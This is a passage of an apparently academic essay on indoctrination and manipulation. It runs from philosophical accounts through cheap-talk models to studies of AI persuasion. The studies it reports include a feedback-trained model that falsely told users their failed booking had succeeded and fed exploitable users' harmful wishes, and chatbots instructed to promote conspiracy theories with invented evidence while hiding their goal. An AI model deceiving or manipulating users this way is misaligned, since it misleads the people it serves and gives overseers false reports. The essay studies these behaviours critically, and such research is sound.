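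Siegel agrees that the outcome is what matters, but he thinks closed-mindedness is a symptom of a deeper fault, a style of believing that doesn't depend on evidence, whatever its cause. The difference matters for credulous or lazy pupils, who may hold a belief without regard to evidence and yet have no attachment to it. Callan and Arena would therefore not count the teaching that made them this way as indoctrination.

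Raimondi, building on an account by the philosopher Gideon Yaffe, describes the outcome as a defective way of responding to reasons. In Raimondi's example, a brother and sister who have grown up under a dictator they revere come across a pamphlet listing his crimes. The brother glances at it and throws it away. The sister reads every word and admires the leader more, because she takes his abuses of power as a sign of strength. Both can reason well about other things, but they cannot treat any information about the leader as a reason against him.

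Anna would also throw away a pamphlet claiming that seven eights are 54, and nobody would call her closed-minded. The definition allows this because she owes little regard to a bad reason. So we can't tell that someone is closed-minded just because they refuse to change their mind. We also have to know how good the opposing reasons are, which is the kind of substantive judgment Pavel says a neutral definition can't avoid.

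One way to reduce this difficulty is to imagine that the teacher had made a mistake. If Anna's class had chanted "54" for seven times eight, someone would discover the error the first time they counted the squares on a seven-by-eight grid, and most of the children would readily give it up. Anna can correct errors she learns this way, even though she is given no reasons at the time.

For Ben, the answer depends on what else he learns. If his parents answer his doubts, tell him what the neighbours believe and stay affectionate when he disagrees, he may keep the creed for life, but he could leave it. If they teach him the same creed and add that doubting it is wicked, they are teaching what Ranalli's *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022) calls "epistemically insulating content", meaning content that makes it reprehensible to consider the alternatives seriously. A test for such content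 is practical because an inspector can look for the warning in a textbook without waiting for Ben to grow up. It would miss a parent who never calls doubt wicked but goes silent for a week whenever Ben expresses one.

### The people around the child

A single lesson seldom determines whether a child can revise a belief. Taylor's *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) therefore gives a system-based account, in which people with authority indoctrinate when they help produce or reinforce closed-mindedness. An hour of religious instruction a week may do little to close a child's mind if school and friends offer other views, but much more in a village where the teacher, the shopkeeper and every relative share the creed and disapprove of anyone who questions it.

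Everyone Anna meets agrees that seven eights are 56, just as everyone in Ben's village agrees on the creed, so unanimity alone can't be the fault. The two cases differ in what happens to someone who reports a mistake. If the printer misprinted the answer as 54 in the school's tables, a child who pointed it out would probably get praise, and the printer would correct the next edition. A child in Ben's village who reports an error in the creed may lose his friends.

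Pavel thinks this approach is the most promising of the philosophical definitions but rejects it. It would be very hard to find out what every pupil hears at home, and the same lesson would count as indoctrination for some pupils in a class but not for others. She also suspects that people would apply it unevenly, worrying about a child whose mind is closed about religion but not about one whose mind is closed about individual liberty.

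The second objection seems the least serious, since the same medicine can help one patient and harm another. Still, it shows that the account is better suited to deciding what a school should add to a child's education than whether one teacher did wrong. The charge of unevenness is a reason to ask the secular child the same questions, which the account allows.

### Values the learner only partly grasps

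Novices also can't fully judge whether a lesson meant to change what they value is worthwhile until it has worked. This is true even of those who reason well, such as an adult who signs up for a music appreciation class without yet enjoying the music. The boy who hated mathematics until his first lesson had the same difficulty.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, calls such a learner an aspirant. If the new value followed from her old ones, she would not really be changing, and if it had no connection with them, the change would not be her own doing. Callard's solution is to let the person the aspirant is trying to become set the standard. The aspirant acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, part of which she can appreciate now and part of which only her later self will fully see. Teachers can help her change but can't do it for her.

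This gives a better account of endorsement for novices than asking them beforehand or waiting until they approve, because it takes into account what they do while they are learning. If a learner practises when no one makes her, notices her own mistakes and asks for help understanding, the change is at least partly her own. The original Bob was not trying to appreciate conspiracy videos, so his later enthusiasm for them doesn't show that he was an aspirant.

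Callard's account of aspiration is harder to apply to children. Anna is not trying to learn to value mathematics when she chants her tables, though at ten she might stay indoors to finish a puzzle. Ben is not an aspirant at six either, but he might be one at thirteen if he wants to understand why his grandmother prays. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, doubts that children should count as aspirants at all, and objects that even Callard's adults never seem to want to do the thing they are learning to value.

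Callard's account of aspiration also has difficulty with bad aims. A cult recruit may work hard, with a mentor's devoted help, towards a holiness she only dimly understands. Callard describes aspiration as a form of learning about value, which suggests that the value must be real. If so, the recruit doesn't count as an aspirant, but someone must first decide that the cult's holiness is worthless.

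### How far later correction can be checked

Few people have tested the outcome criterion on particular teachers. Lang reviewed about a century of debate and found no recorded case in which the dominant understanding of indoctrination had led anyone to identify a specific indoctrinator or persuade one to change. Witmer's lecture slides at the University of Florida (2023) suggest this is partly because a closed mind can be hard to detect. Some people show one plainly by ending the conversation with outrage, insults or jokes. With others, an observer has to follow the argument closely enough to see whether they persistently rely on bad reasons, and people find this laborious and do it badly. Even a clearly closed mind may have many causes besides the teacher. Raimondi likewise thinks the same defective pattern can arise in an echo chamber without anyone planning it.

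A fair test would also have to measure how well pupils judge evidence, not just how willing they are to change their minds. Siegel points out that an open-minded person can consider every objection and still assess them all badly. Suppose we show three pupils strong evidence against some false things they have learned and weak evidence against some true ones. The first gives up 80% of the false beliefs and 10% of the true ones, the second gives up 80% of both, and the third gives up 5% of both. The second looks credulous and the third closed-minded. A test that used only the false beliefs would give the first two the same score.

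Teachers could run such a test on arithmetic within a term, but not on the last judgment, because there is no agreed evidence to show Ben. At best, they could ask about related questions that evidence can settle, such as when people wrote a sacred text, and see whether he will consider the answer. Timing also makes the test harder. Researchers can try to correct an adult's AI-induced belief soon after producing it, but someone taught a creed in childhood may not meet a serious challenge to it until twenty years later.

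The correctability test also misses some wrongs. The furnace buyer will gladly change his mind when the first bill arrives, so the salesman's influence was correctable, but it was still manipulation. Ben may abandon the creed at twenty after years of nightmares about judgment. Merry accepts that some people never escape fears instilled in early childhood, but even those who do have lost something they can't recover by changing their minds later.

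Some false beliefs also produce evidence in their own favour. Raimondi cites the philosopher J. P. White's example of teachers who try to fix in pupils' minds the belief that their intelligence is limited. If this belief has led a girl to stop studying, her marks will seem to confirm it, even if she looks at them with an open mind.

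## The teacher's motives and incentives

A teacher who convinces a girl that her intelligence is limited may want her to keep believing it whatever marks she gets. He may only want her to stop asking for extra help, and not care what makes her stop. Or his school may save money on every pupil who leaves the advanced class. The girl could end up with the same belief in each case, but the cases differ in the teacher's intention, his attitude towards her reasoning, and his payoffs (what he gains or loses depending on what she believes).

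A furnace salesman who knows his furnace is expensive usually has all three faults, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others. Suppose a physics teacher on a fixed salary is so tired of people who deny the moon landings that she wants her pupils to keep believing the landings happened, whatever anyone shows them. That intention is a fault, but she teaches from photographs and rock samples because she wants the pupils to see the reasons, and she earns nothing extra if they believe her. A substitute teacher who mocks doubters to get through the lesson quickly is careless about reasons, but he wouldn't mind if the class changed its mind next week, and his pay doesn't depend on what they believe. And a salesman on commission may still recommend a furnace only when he thinks it is the cheapest to run.

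### Wanting a belief to survive the evidence

Burtt (2007), in *Intention Is Not Enough*, quotes Snook's version of the intention criterion, under which a person indoctrinates if he teaches a proposition P "with the intention that the pupil or pupils believe P regardless of the evidence". The criterion puts the responsibility on the teacher, and it explains why we don't accuse a good teacher of indoctrination when one lazy pupil learns her conclusions by heart.

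Burtt argues that intending to indoctrinate is neither necessary nor sufficient for indoctrination. A teacher with strong religious beliefs may be certain that any possible evidence would support them. She presents reasons and evidence, and doesn't intend to indoctrinate anyone. But she has authority over her students and decides which evidence they consider, so they may still come to hold her view in a way that contrary evidence can't affect. Another teacher may intend to indoctrinate but do it so badly that the students see through the plan. Burtt calls this a failed attempt at indoctrination.

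Snook could accept the case of the failed attempt, since we blame people for attempts too. The devout teacher is a harder case for him, because her sincerity does not make her students better off. The physics teacher is also hard for him. His definition counts her as an indoctrinator, even though her pupils are learning to judge evidence and may later apply that skill to her conclusions.

Burtt prefers the account of Thomas Green, a contemporary of Snook's, which is mainly about how students end up holding their beliefs. Barbara Peterson had objected that we can never be sure the teacher caused students to hold their beliefs in that way. Burtt replies that we are just as unsure of a teacher's intentions. He would judge a long period of teaching rather than a single lesson, and ask whether the teacher's conduct tends to give students a habit of believing things without evidence. This is close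 to the outcome criterion and seems right about the students, but intention still matters for deciding how much to blame the teacher.

### Not caring how the belief comes about

Baron (2003), in *Manipulativeness*, examines the character of manipulative people rather than particular acts. She treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, one of two extremes with a virtue between them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the manipulative person goes too far in influencing others, or does it in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. Someone at the opposite extreme would let a drunk friend drive home rather than interfere. Tillson's doctor, who never told his patient that smoking causes cancer because the patient never asked, has the same vice as that friend.

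Influencing someone too much isn't always manipulation, however. The encyclopedia points out that someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has asked him to stop is influencing her too much but not manipulating her.

In later work, Baron adds that the manipulator aims to get another person to do what she wants and is reckless about how she does it, though she need not be aware of this aim. The philosopher Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be using the gifts to make her relatives feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to. A teacher who looks wounded whenever a pupil disagrees with him may be doing the same thing.

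In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that all manipulation is negligent influence, meaning that the manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, where the speaker, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true.

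Klenk's account depends partly on whether the person would have chosen a different method if the one they used had not revealed reasons. Suppose the geologist finds out that her students agree with her about the rocks only because they like her. She would change the lesson, whereas a salesman who found out that his customers buy furnaces because they like him would probably try to be more likeable.

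Like Gorin, Klenk thinks a politician can manipulate voters with good arguments. In his example, a politician wins an election by arguing well for protecting the environment, though she doesn't care about the environment. But he doesn't think a marketer manipulates anyone by putting up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine, even if the marketer doesn't care about every reader's goals.

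Both give their audience good reasons, so the difference must lie in why they chose to give them. On Klenk's account, the marketer is a manipulator if he would have used a misleading poster had it sold more, even though his actual poster is accurate and a patient can safely rely on it. The account is therefore more useful for deciding whether to trust the marketer's next poster than for judging this one.

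Klenk also thinks manipulation isn't always wrong. Parents often just want a small child to do something and don't explain why. He counts this as manipulation, but thinks it becomes less acceptable as the child grows more able to respond to reasons. That is a sensible view of Anna and her multiplication tables, but it means we can't decide whether to object to a lesson just by showing that it is manipulative.

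### How much a biased teacher can say

Economists have worked out in some detail how payoffs affect what people can tell each other. Suppose the truth is a number ω between 0 and 1, and the learner's estimate of it is a. Three teachers might have these payoffs:

- cooperative teacher: −(a − ω)²
- biased expert: −(a − ω − b)²
- advocate: a

If the truth is 0.3, the cooperative teacher does best when the learner's estimate is 0.3, an expert with a bias b of 0.05 does best when it is 0.35, and the advocate does best when it is 1. The biased expert is probably the most realistic, since most teachers care at least somewhat about the truth but also have other interests.

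Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study what an expert can communicate when her interests differ from her listener's. For example, suppose a singing teacher can judge a boy's talent on a scale from 0 to 1, where every level is equally likely. He wants an accurate estimate so that he can decide how seriously to train. She wants him to overestimate his talent by 0.05, because keen pupils buy more lessons. She can say whatever she likes without penalty, and he can't check it.

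If he took her numbers literally, she would add 0.05 to each. If he knew this and subtracted 0.05, she would add 0.10, and so on, so she can't credibly report exact numbers. Sobel and Crawford show that in equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only their own behaviour, she in effect reports only which of several intervals his talent lies in.

The lengths of the intervals depend on which message the teacher prefers for a pupil at a boundary. When the boy hears a message, his best guess is the middle of the corresponding interval. If his talent is exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the teacher must be indifferent between the two messages, or she would want to move the boundary. She wants him to estimate his talent at b above the boundary, so that point must be halfway between the middles of the two intervals. This is possible only if the upper interval is longer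 than the lower one by 4b.

With N intervals, the lengths are therefore ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and they add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b. That total must be 1, and ℓ must be greater than zero, so N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the teacher can send at most three different messages. She might say "weak" for a talent below 0.13, "promising" between 0.13 and 0.47, and "gifted" above 0.47. The boy would then estimate his talent at 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

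The table shows how this changes with the bias. The last column gives the reduction in the average squared error of the boy's estimate, compared with hearing nothing.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Reduction in the learner's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100% |
| 1/100 | 7 | 96% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 81% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.24 | 2 | 6% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 0% |

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives exact thresholds for the teacher's bias. It must be below 1/4 for two messages to be possible, below 1/12 for three and below 1/24 for four. At 1/4 or above, only one message is possible, so the teacher can't convey any information.

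So a learner shouldn't dismiss everyone who has something to gain. The slightly biased teacher still tells the boy a lot, provided he treats "gifted" as a rough category and gives little weight to the difference between "gifted" and "extremely gifted". Bad news from her is more precise than good news, since "weak" covers 13% of the scale and "gifted" covers 53%. This resembles Levy's point that we should take an admission more seriously when it goes against the speaker's interests.

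A teacher with a bias of 1/4 still cares a good deal about the truth. She would want a boy with a talent of 0.3 to believe it was 0.55, but she would be unhappy if he thought he was a genius. Yet he could learn nothing from what she said, just as a tenant who knew the landlord's purpose could learn nothing from the landlord's example.

The teacher loses from her bias too. At b = 1/20, her average loss is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if she could commit to reporting the exact truth. She would still prefer the learner to think a little better of himself, but she loses more from his large errors than from his seeing himself accurately. She could therefore benefit from charging a flat fee for assessments and refusing to teach anyone she has assessed, because the learner would then have reason to believe her.

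### What the model leaves out

The formula gives the largest possible number of messages, and people may communicate less. If the boy has decided to ignore everything the teacher says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and he then has no reason to listen. This can happen even when she has no bias. The model also assumes that he knows how biased she is, but pupils seldom know this.

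More importantly, the model assumes that lying carries no penalty. *Truth and Deception* (2026) analyses a related model in which it can carry one. In one kind of equilibrium, messages convey nothing when there is no penalty but become fully informative when there is a small one.

Even a slight dislike of lying in the teacher can help the pupil learn the truth. Suppose the singing teacher loses c times the square of any exaggeration, and her scores can go above 1. If the boy subtracts a fixed amount k from every score, her best exaggeration is (k + b)/(1 + c), which equals k when k = b/c. With b = 1/20 and c = 1/10, she adds 0.5 to every score, he subtracts 0.5, and he learns exactly how talented he is. A pupil who didn't know about the exaggeration would take the same scores at face value and overestimate his talent by half the scale.

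A slight dislike of lying makes a teacher's exaggeration predictable. This helps aware learners, but it is little reason to call her honest.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the biased expert, with biases from 0 to 0.12. Sobel and Crawford's model predicts vague messages, but the language models mostly stated the truth plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they sent were within 0.002 of that sum. At a bias of 0.12, their messages averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 means the messages reveal the truth completely, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. That average excludes one language model, which often ignored the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference.

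The models exaggerated, so the results do not show that they are honest. They also had no incentive to be vague, because the simulated listener had learned from earlier messages how to correct for the exaggeration, and against such a listener intervals would have given the models a lower payoff than exact reports. Models built to reason before answering could often state the correct intervals once they knew how many there should be, so some of them may well be vague when that would raise their payoff. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

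### Incentives to change what someone believes

The singing teacher's payoff depends on what her pupil believes, but such a dependence is not necessarily a warning sign. Researchers who study AI systems can identify it precisely with a *causal influence diagram*, which uses arrows to show what affects what. The diagram has decision nodes for the system's choices, structure nodes for the facts those choices may affect, and utility nodes for what the system's designers train it to increase. According to Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation by AI systems, the system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if a path of arrows runs from its choices, through that thing, to its utility.

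The system that could show Bob conspiracy videos had an incentive to influence his state of mind, because the videos changed him and his new reactions raised its later scores.

The test results a furnace salesman shows a buyer influence what the buyer believes, which in turn affects the salesman's commission. A salaried lecturer earns the same whatever her students believe, so her pay gives her no incentive to manipulate them or to teach them well.

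Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation, whether or not it is harmful. Carroll and colleagues reply with the example of a system that learns how to order maths exercises so that students learn as much as possible. Its designers built it to change students' beliefs, so it has an incentive to do so, and it would be practically useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

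The usual remedies are to remove a system's incentive to influence people, by penalising such influence, or to hide the incentive, by training the system as if its choices had no effect on people. A maths tutor trained in either way would therefore have no reason to prefer a helpful exercise to a useless one.

So the path through the learner's belief can't be what makes the salesman's incentive bad. The relevant difference in the diagram is that the maths tutor's utility depends on both what the student believes and what the right answer is, while the salesman's commission depends only on what the buyer believes. A teacher passes the incentives test if the diagram also has a path from the truth to the teacher's payoff.

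The truth nearly always affects the teacher's reward through some measurement. The maths tutor is rewarded when the student's answer matches the exam's answer key, so if the key contains a mistake, the tutor has an incentive to teach the mistake. If students rate the tutor instead, the truth affects its reward only as far as they can recognise it. A tutor that earns high ratings for making students feel clever has incentives much closer to the salesman's.

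Drawing the diagram can also be difficult. Carroll and colleagues point out that it is often unclear which nodes to include because, for example, a person's beliefs and preferences may not be neatly separable.

### The paid teacher, the kind deceiver and the honest advocate

A driving instructor who earns a bonus for every pupil who passes the driving test has a strong financial interest in what his pupils believe about road signs. The bonus doesn't make him a manipulator. He passes the incentives test because he earns the bonus by getting pupils to believe what the signs really mean.

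Good incentives don't guarantee good teaching, though. Suppose a father cares only about his daughter being right about the risks of smoking, and invents an uncle who died of lung cancer. He has a cooperative teacher's incentives, since he gains nothing if she believes something false about those risks, but he still deceives her, much like the teacher who used a false number to lead a learner to the true slope of a line. Rewarding a teacher when the learner reaches true conclusions can even encourage false evidence, unless the reward also depends on how he teaches.

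Good teaching doesn't require good incentives either. A salesman on commission can recommend only furnaces he believes in, despite his incentive to do otherwise. A barrister's fee may depend on winning, but she can still refuse to mislead the jury.

Carroll and colleagues explain that an AI system, too, may never act on an incentive to manipulate, for example because it had too little data or training to discover how. They add that a system without such an incentive could still behave manipulatively because it learned from novels and internet posts in which people manipulate each other. They still expect incentives in training to cause a significant share of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice, so changing those incentives is worthwhile even though it doesn't guarantee that a system won't manipulate.

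The incentives test mainly helps a learner decide how far to rely on a teacher's word. Who is paying the teacher matters a great deal when he tells her that she is gifted, but hardly at all when he gives her a geometry proof that she can check herself.

### Language models trained to please their users

Language models trained on people's reactions are a good case for studying incentives, because the developers know exactly what they reward. In an early experiment of this kind, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of the time, to earn approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In each round, the model talked to these users, and the training then made its highest-rated responses more likely and its lowest-rated ones less likely.

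In each conversation, the user asked for support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice about something harmful they were considering, or opinions about politics. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that perhaps they shouldn't travel. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had almost always behaved well.

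Williams and colleagues designed some of the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. They therefore made only a minority of users exploitable in the support conversations. From their descriptions, these users seemed gullible or heavily dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

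A model can win more approval by giving harmful encouragement only to the users who approve of it. Suppose 2% of users are exploitable and approve only of harmful encouragement, while everyone else approves only of good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice pleases 98% of users, a model that gives everyone harmful encouragement pleases 2%, and a model that can tell the two groups apart can please them all. Someone who checked a random sample of that third model's conversations would see good advice about 98% of the time.

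Adding ordinary safety training throughout did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and for telling people what they want to hear.

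Developers have since published results from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that used the heart emoji people can add to a chatbot's reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as part of the reward for training the chatbot. The other parts were scores for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3).

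They then compared three versions, each on at least a million prompts from users. Giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0.1 increased the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased it by 28%, which would be a rise from about 10 to about 13 hearts per 10,000 replies. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The most visible change was a more cheerful, bubbly tone. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot started adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation.

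The model that predicted hearts also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom reward a chatbot for turning them down. This kind of incentive led the simulated booking assistant to lie. But Han and colleagues measured hearts, tone, helpfulness and safety, not whether users came to believe anything false. Their results show that training can make a chatbot noticeably better at pleasing real people, but not that it manipulated them.

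*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on another public chatbot, found similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users often waited for a final answer before giving a rating and left clarifying questions unrated, so a model that predicted ratings scored long answers above useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. After an experiment failed, the developers stopped using these predictions as a direct training reward and used them only as one of several scores for ranking possible answers.

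### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

It is unclear whether the booking assistant intended to deceive anyone. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by Zachary Kenton and others to identify agents by whether they would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. Testers could apply this to the booking assistant by retraining it with users who can see the error message. If it stopped making false statements but started talking people out of booking, that would suggest its behaviour is organised around getting approval. We still would not know whether the system has anything like a human intention.

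The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to respond to such cases. We could say that manipulation never requires intention, that these systems don't manipulate, or that they do so only in a looser sense. Klenk's account avoids this choice because its only test is whether the method of influence was selected to reveal reasons. Training selected the assistant's replies for earning approval, so under this test the lie about the booking counts as manipulation, regardless of what happened inside the model.

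Klenk's 2022 chapter adds an argument from the victim's side. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello would have the same complaint about how he came to suspect his wife, even if she had been unfaithful. This seems right, but Othello might also want to know whom to blame, and it is not obvious that he could blame a cyborg.

Another option in the encyclopedia is to call an algorithm manipulative when its designers took too little care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This extends Baron's idea of recklessness to people who never meet the learner. How much care is enough depends on what designers can be expected to know. A company that trained a chatbot directly on hearts or thumbs-up ratings today could hardly claim it had no warning of the risk.

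## Experiments in which AI systems informed or misled people

Teachers and manipulators usually differ in more than their aims. One may be more fluent, more likeable or better informed, so it is hard to tell which difference affected the learner. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by telling the same language model to argue for something true or something false in the same kind of conversation.

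*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Only people whose rating was between 25 and 75 took part, which excluded firm believers and firm sceptics. In three of the experiments, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side.

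The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Average belief started at about 55, rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between the rise and the fall could easily be due to chance. The table gives the results for this and five other versions. An automated fact-checker scored the chatbots' claims from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the share that scored below 40.

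| Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
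| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The fourth experiment tested leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in 15.6%. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

Arguing for the truth did have one advantage, in that it more often produced large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But on average, a chatbot allowed to lie was about as persuasive on either side.

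Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had a chatbot argue for right or wrong answers to puzzles about physics, probability and logic, all of which had definite answers. In their first experiment, participants with little confidence in their own answer adopted the chatbot's 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Across their experiments, participants were more likely to adopt right answers than wrong ones only when they were already confident in their own. We therefore can't infer that a belief is true from how readily a learner accepted it.

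Both chatbots in Costello and colleagues' experiments were advocates, even the one that debunked conspiracy theories. Its instructions were to argue against whatever theory the participant named, and it led people towards the truth because most of the theories were false (a fact-check classified 91% as false and only 2% as true). Whoever wrote the two chatbots' instructions could predict which way beliefs would move without knowing anything about the theory. GPT-5.2 behaved more like a teacher whose message depends on the facts. To be sure of that, testers would have to give it real conspiracies too, such as Watergate, and see whether it argued for them.

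### Accurate claims and false conclusions

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This reduced the misleading effect to 4.6 points and left the debunking effect at 11.0. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory but didn't, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations but still rose by about 8 points in the rest.

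The researchers attribute the remaining effect to *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements, for example by stressing suggestive facts or leaving out context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the chatbot raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. A truth test that checked claims one at a time would therefore pass most of what the restricted chatbot said, as it would pass the furnace salesman's genuine test results.

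In the third experiment, the AI also sometimes supported true beliefs with false evidence. When the version without safeguards argued against theories, 11.8% of its claims were false. With the instruction to be accurate, 4.0% were false, and the debunking worked about as well. The additional false claims therefore seem to have had no benefit, whereas a teacher who gives a biased learner a false number at least saves some effort.

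*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Fact-checkers can't settle whether a policy is good, so accuracy here describes only the evidence the models gave, not the belief they argued for.

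The most persuasive instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. But it also reduced the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% in one version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive features they had tested.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
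|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

These figures imply that the most persuasive chatbots made about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. The inaccurate claims may have been a by-product, since telling one model to use fabricated information made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive. Training another set of models on successful conversations made their claims more accurate without changing how persuasive they were, so accuracy and persuasiveness don't always conflict.

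The number of claims seems to matter more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), chatbots were more persuasive than champion debaters. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

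To apply the rational-channel test, we would need to know why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add some support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases, the listener is weighing reasons. But people may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, and a chatbot can exploit this by producing a long list for either side. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

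Newer models may provide many facts with fewer mistakes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave the same fact-based instruction to a version of GPT-5.6 and tested it with 1,500 British adults. The fact-checking program rated 95.7% of the model's claims as accurate, and the model still moved opinions by 12.6 points on issues where earlier chatbots had been persuasive.

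Labelling the chatbot as AI made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew it was one. But when people also read its instructions, including the instruction to hide its persuasive goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. By the measure introduced earlier, half of the chatbot's influence depended on concealment, even though almost all of its claims were accurate.

It seems reasonable to give accurate facts less weight when a campaign has selected them. How much less is harder to say, because neither this experiment nor Smith and colleagues' included an even-handed chatbot for comparison.

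### Approval from people whom a chatbot misled

Participants in Costello and colleagues' first experiment rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories more highly than the one that debunked them. They gave it 6.15 out of 10 for providing new information, compared with 5.14 for the debunking chatbot, and 4.11 out of 5 for the strength of its arguments, compared with 3.84. On a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative), they gave it 0.83 and the debunking chatbot 0.41. They thought the two were about equally biased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one.

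One likely reason is that people had chosen theories they partly believed, so the misleading chatbot agreed with them while the other chatbot challenged them. A teacher has the same disadvantage when correcting a mistaken belief the pupil is attached to.

Participants gave these ratings without knowing the chatbot's instructions, so the ratings don't measure approval under full information. The researchers later revealed the deception and measured belief in the theory again, but they didn't measure what participants thought of the way the chatbot had influenced them.

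People may also be unable to tell when a chatbot is giving them bad information. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a chatbot's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that it had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people learned which chatbots to trust only when they found out the right answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they adopted the answers of a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and those of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, the rates were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference.

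Even people who noticed the errors couldn't tell whether they were intentional. After talking to a chatbot that was always wrong, participants who had received feedback thought it about equally likely that it was making mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). This is another reason to examine a chatbot's instructions and training rather than rely on users to judge its purpose.

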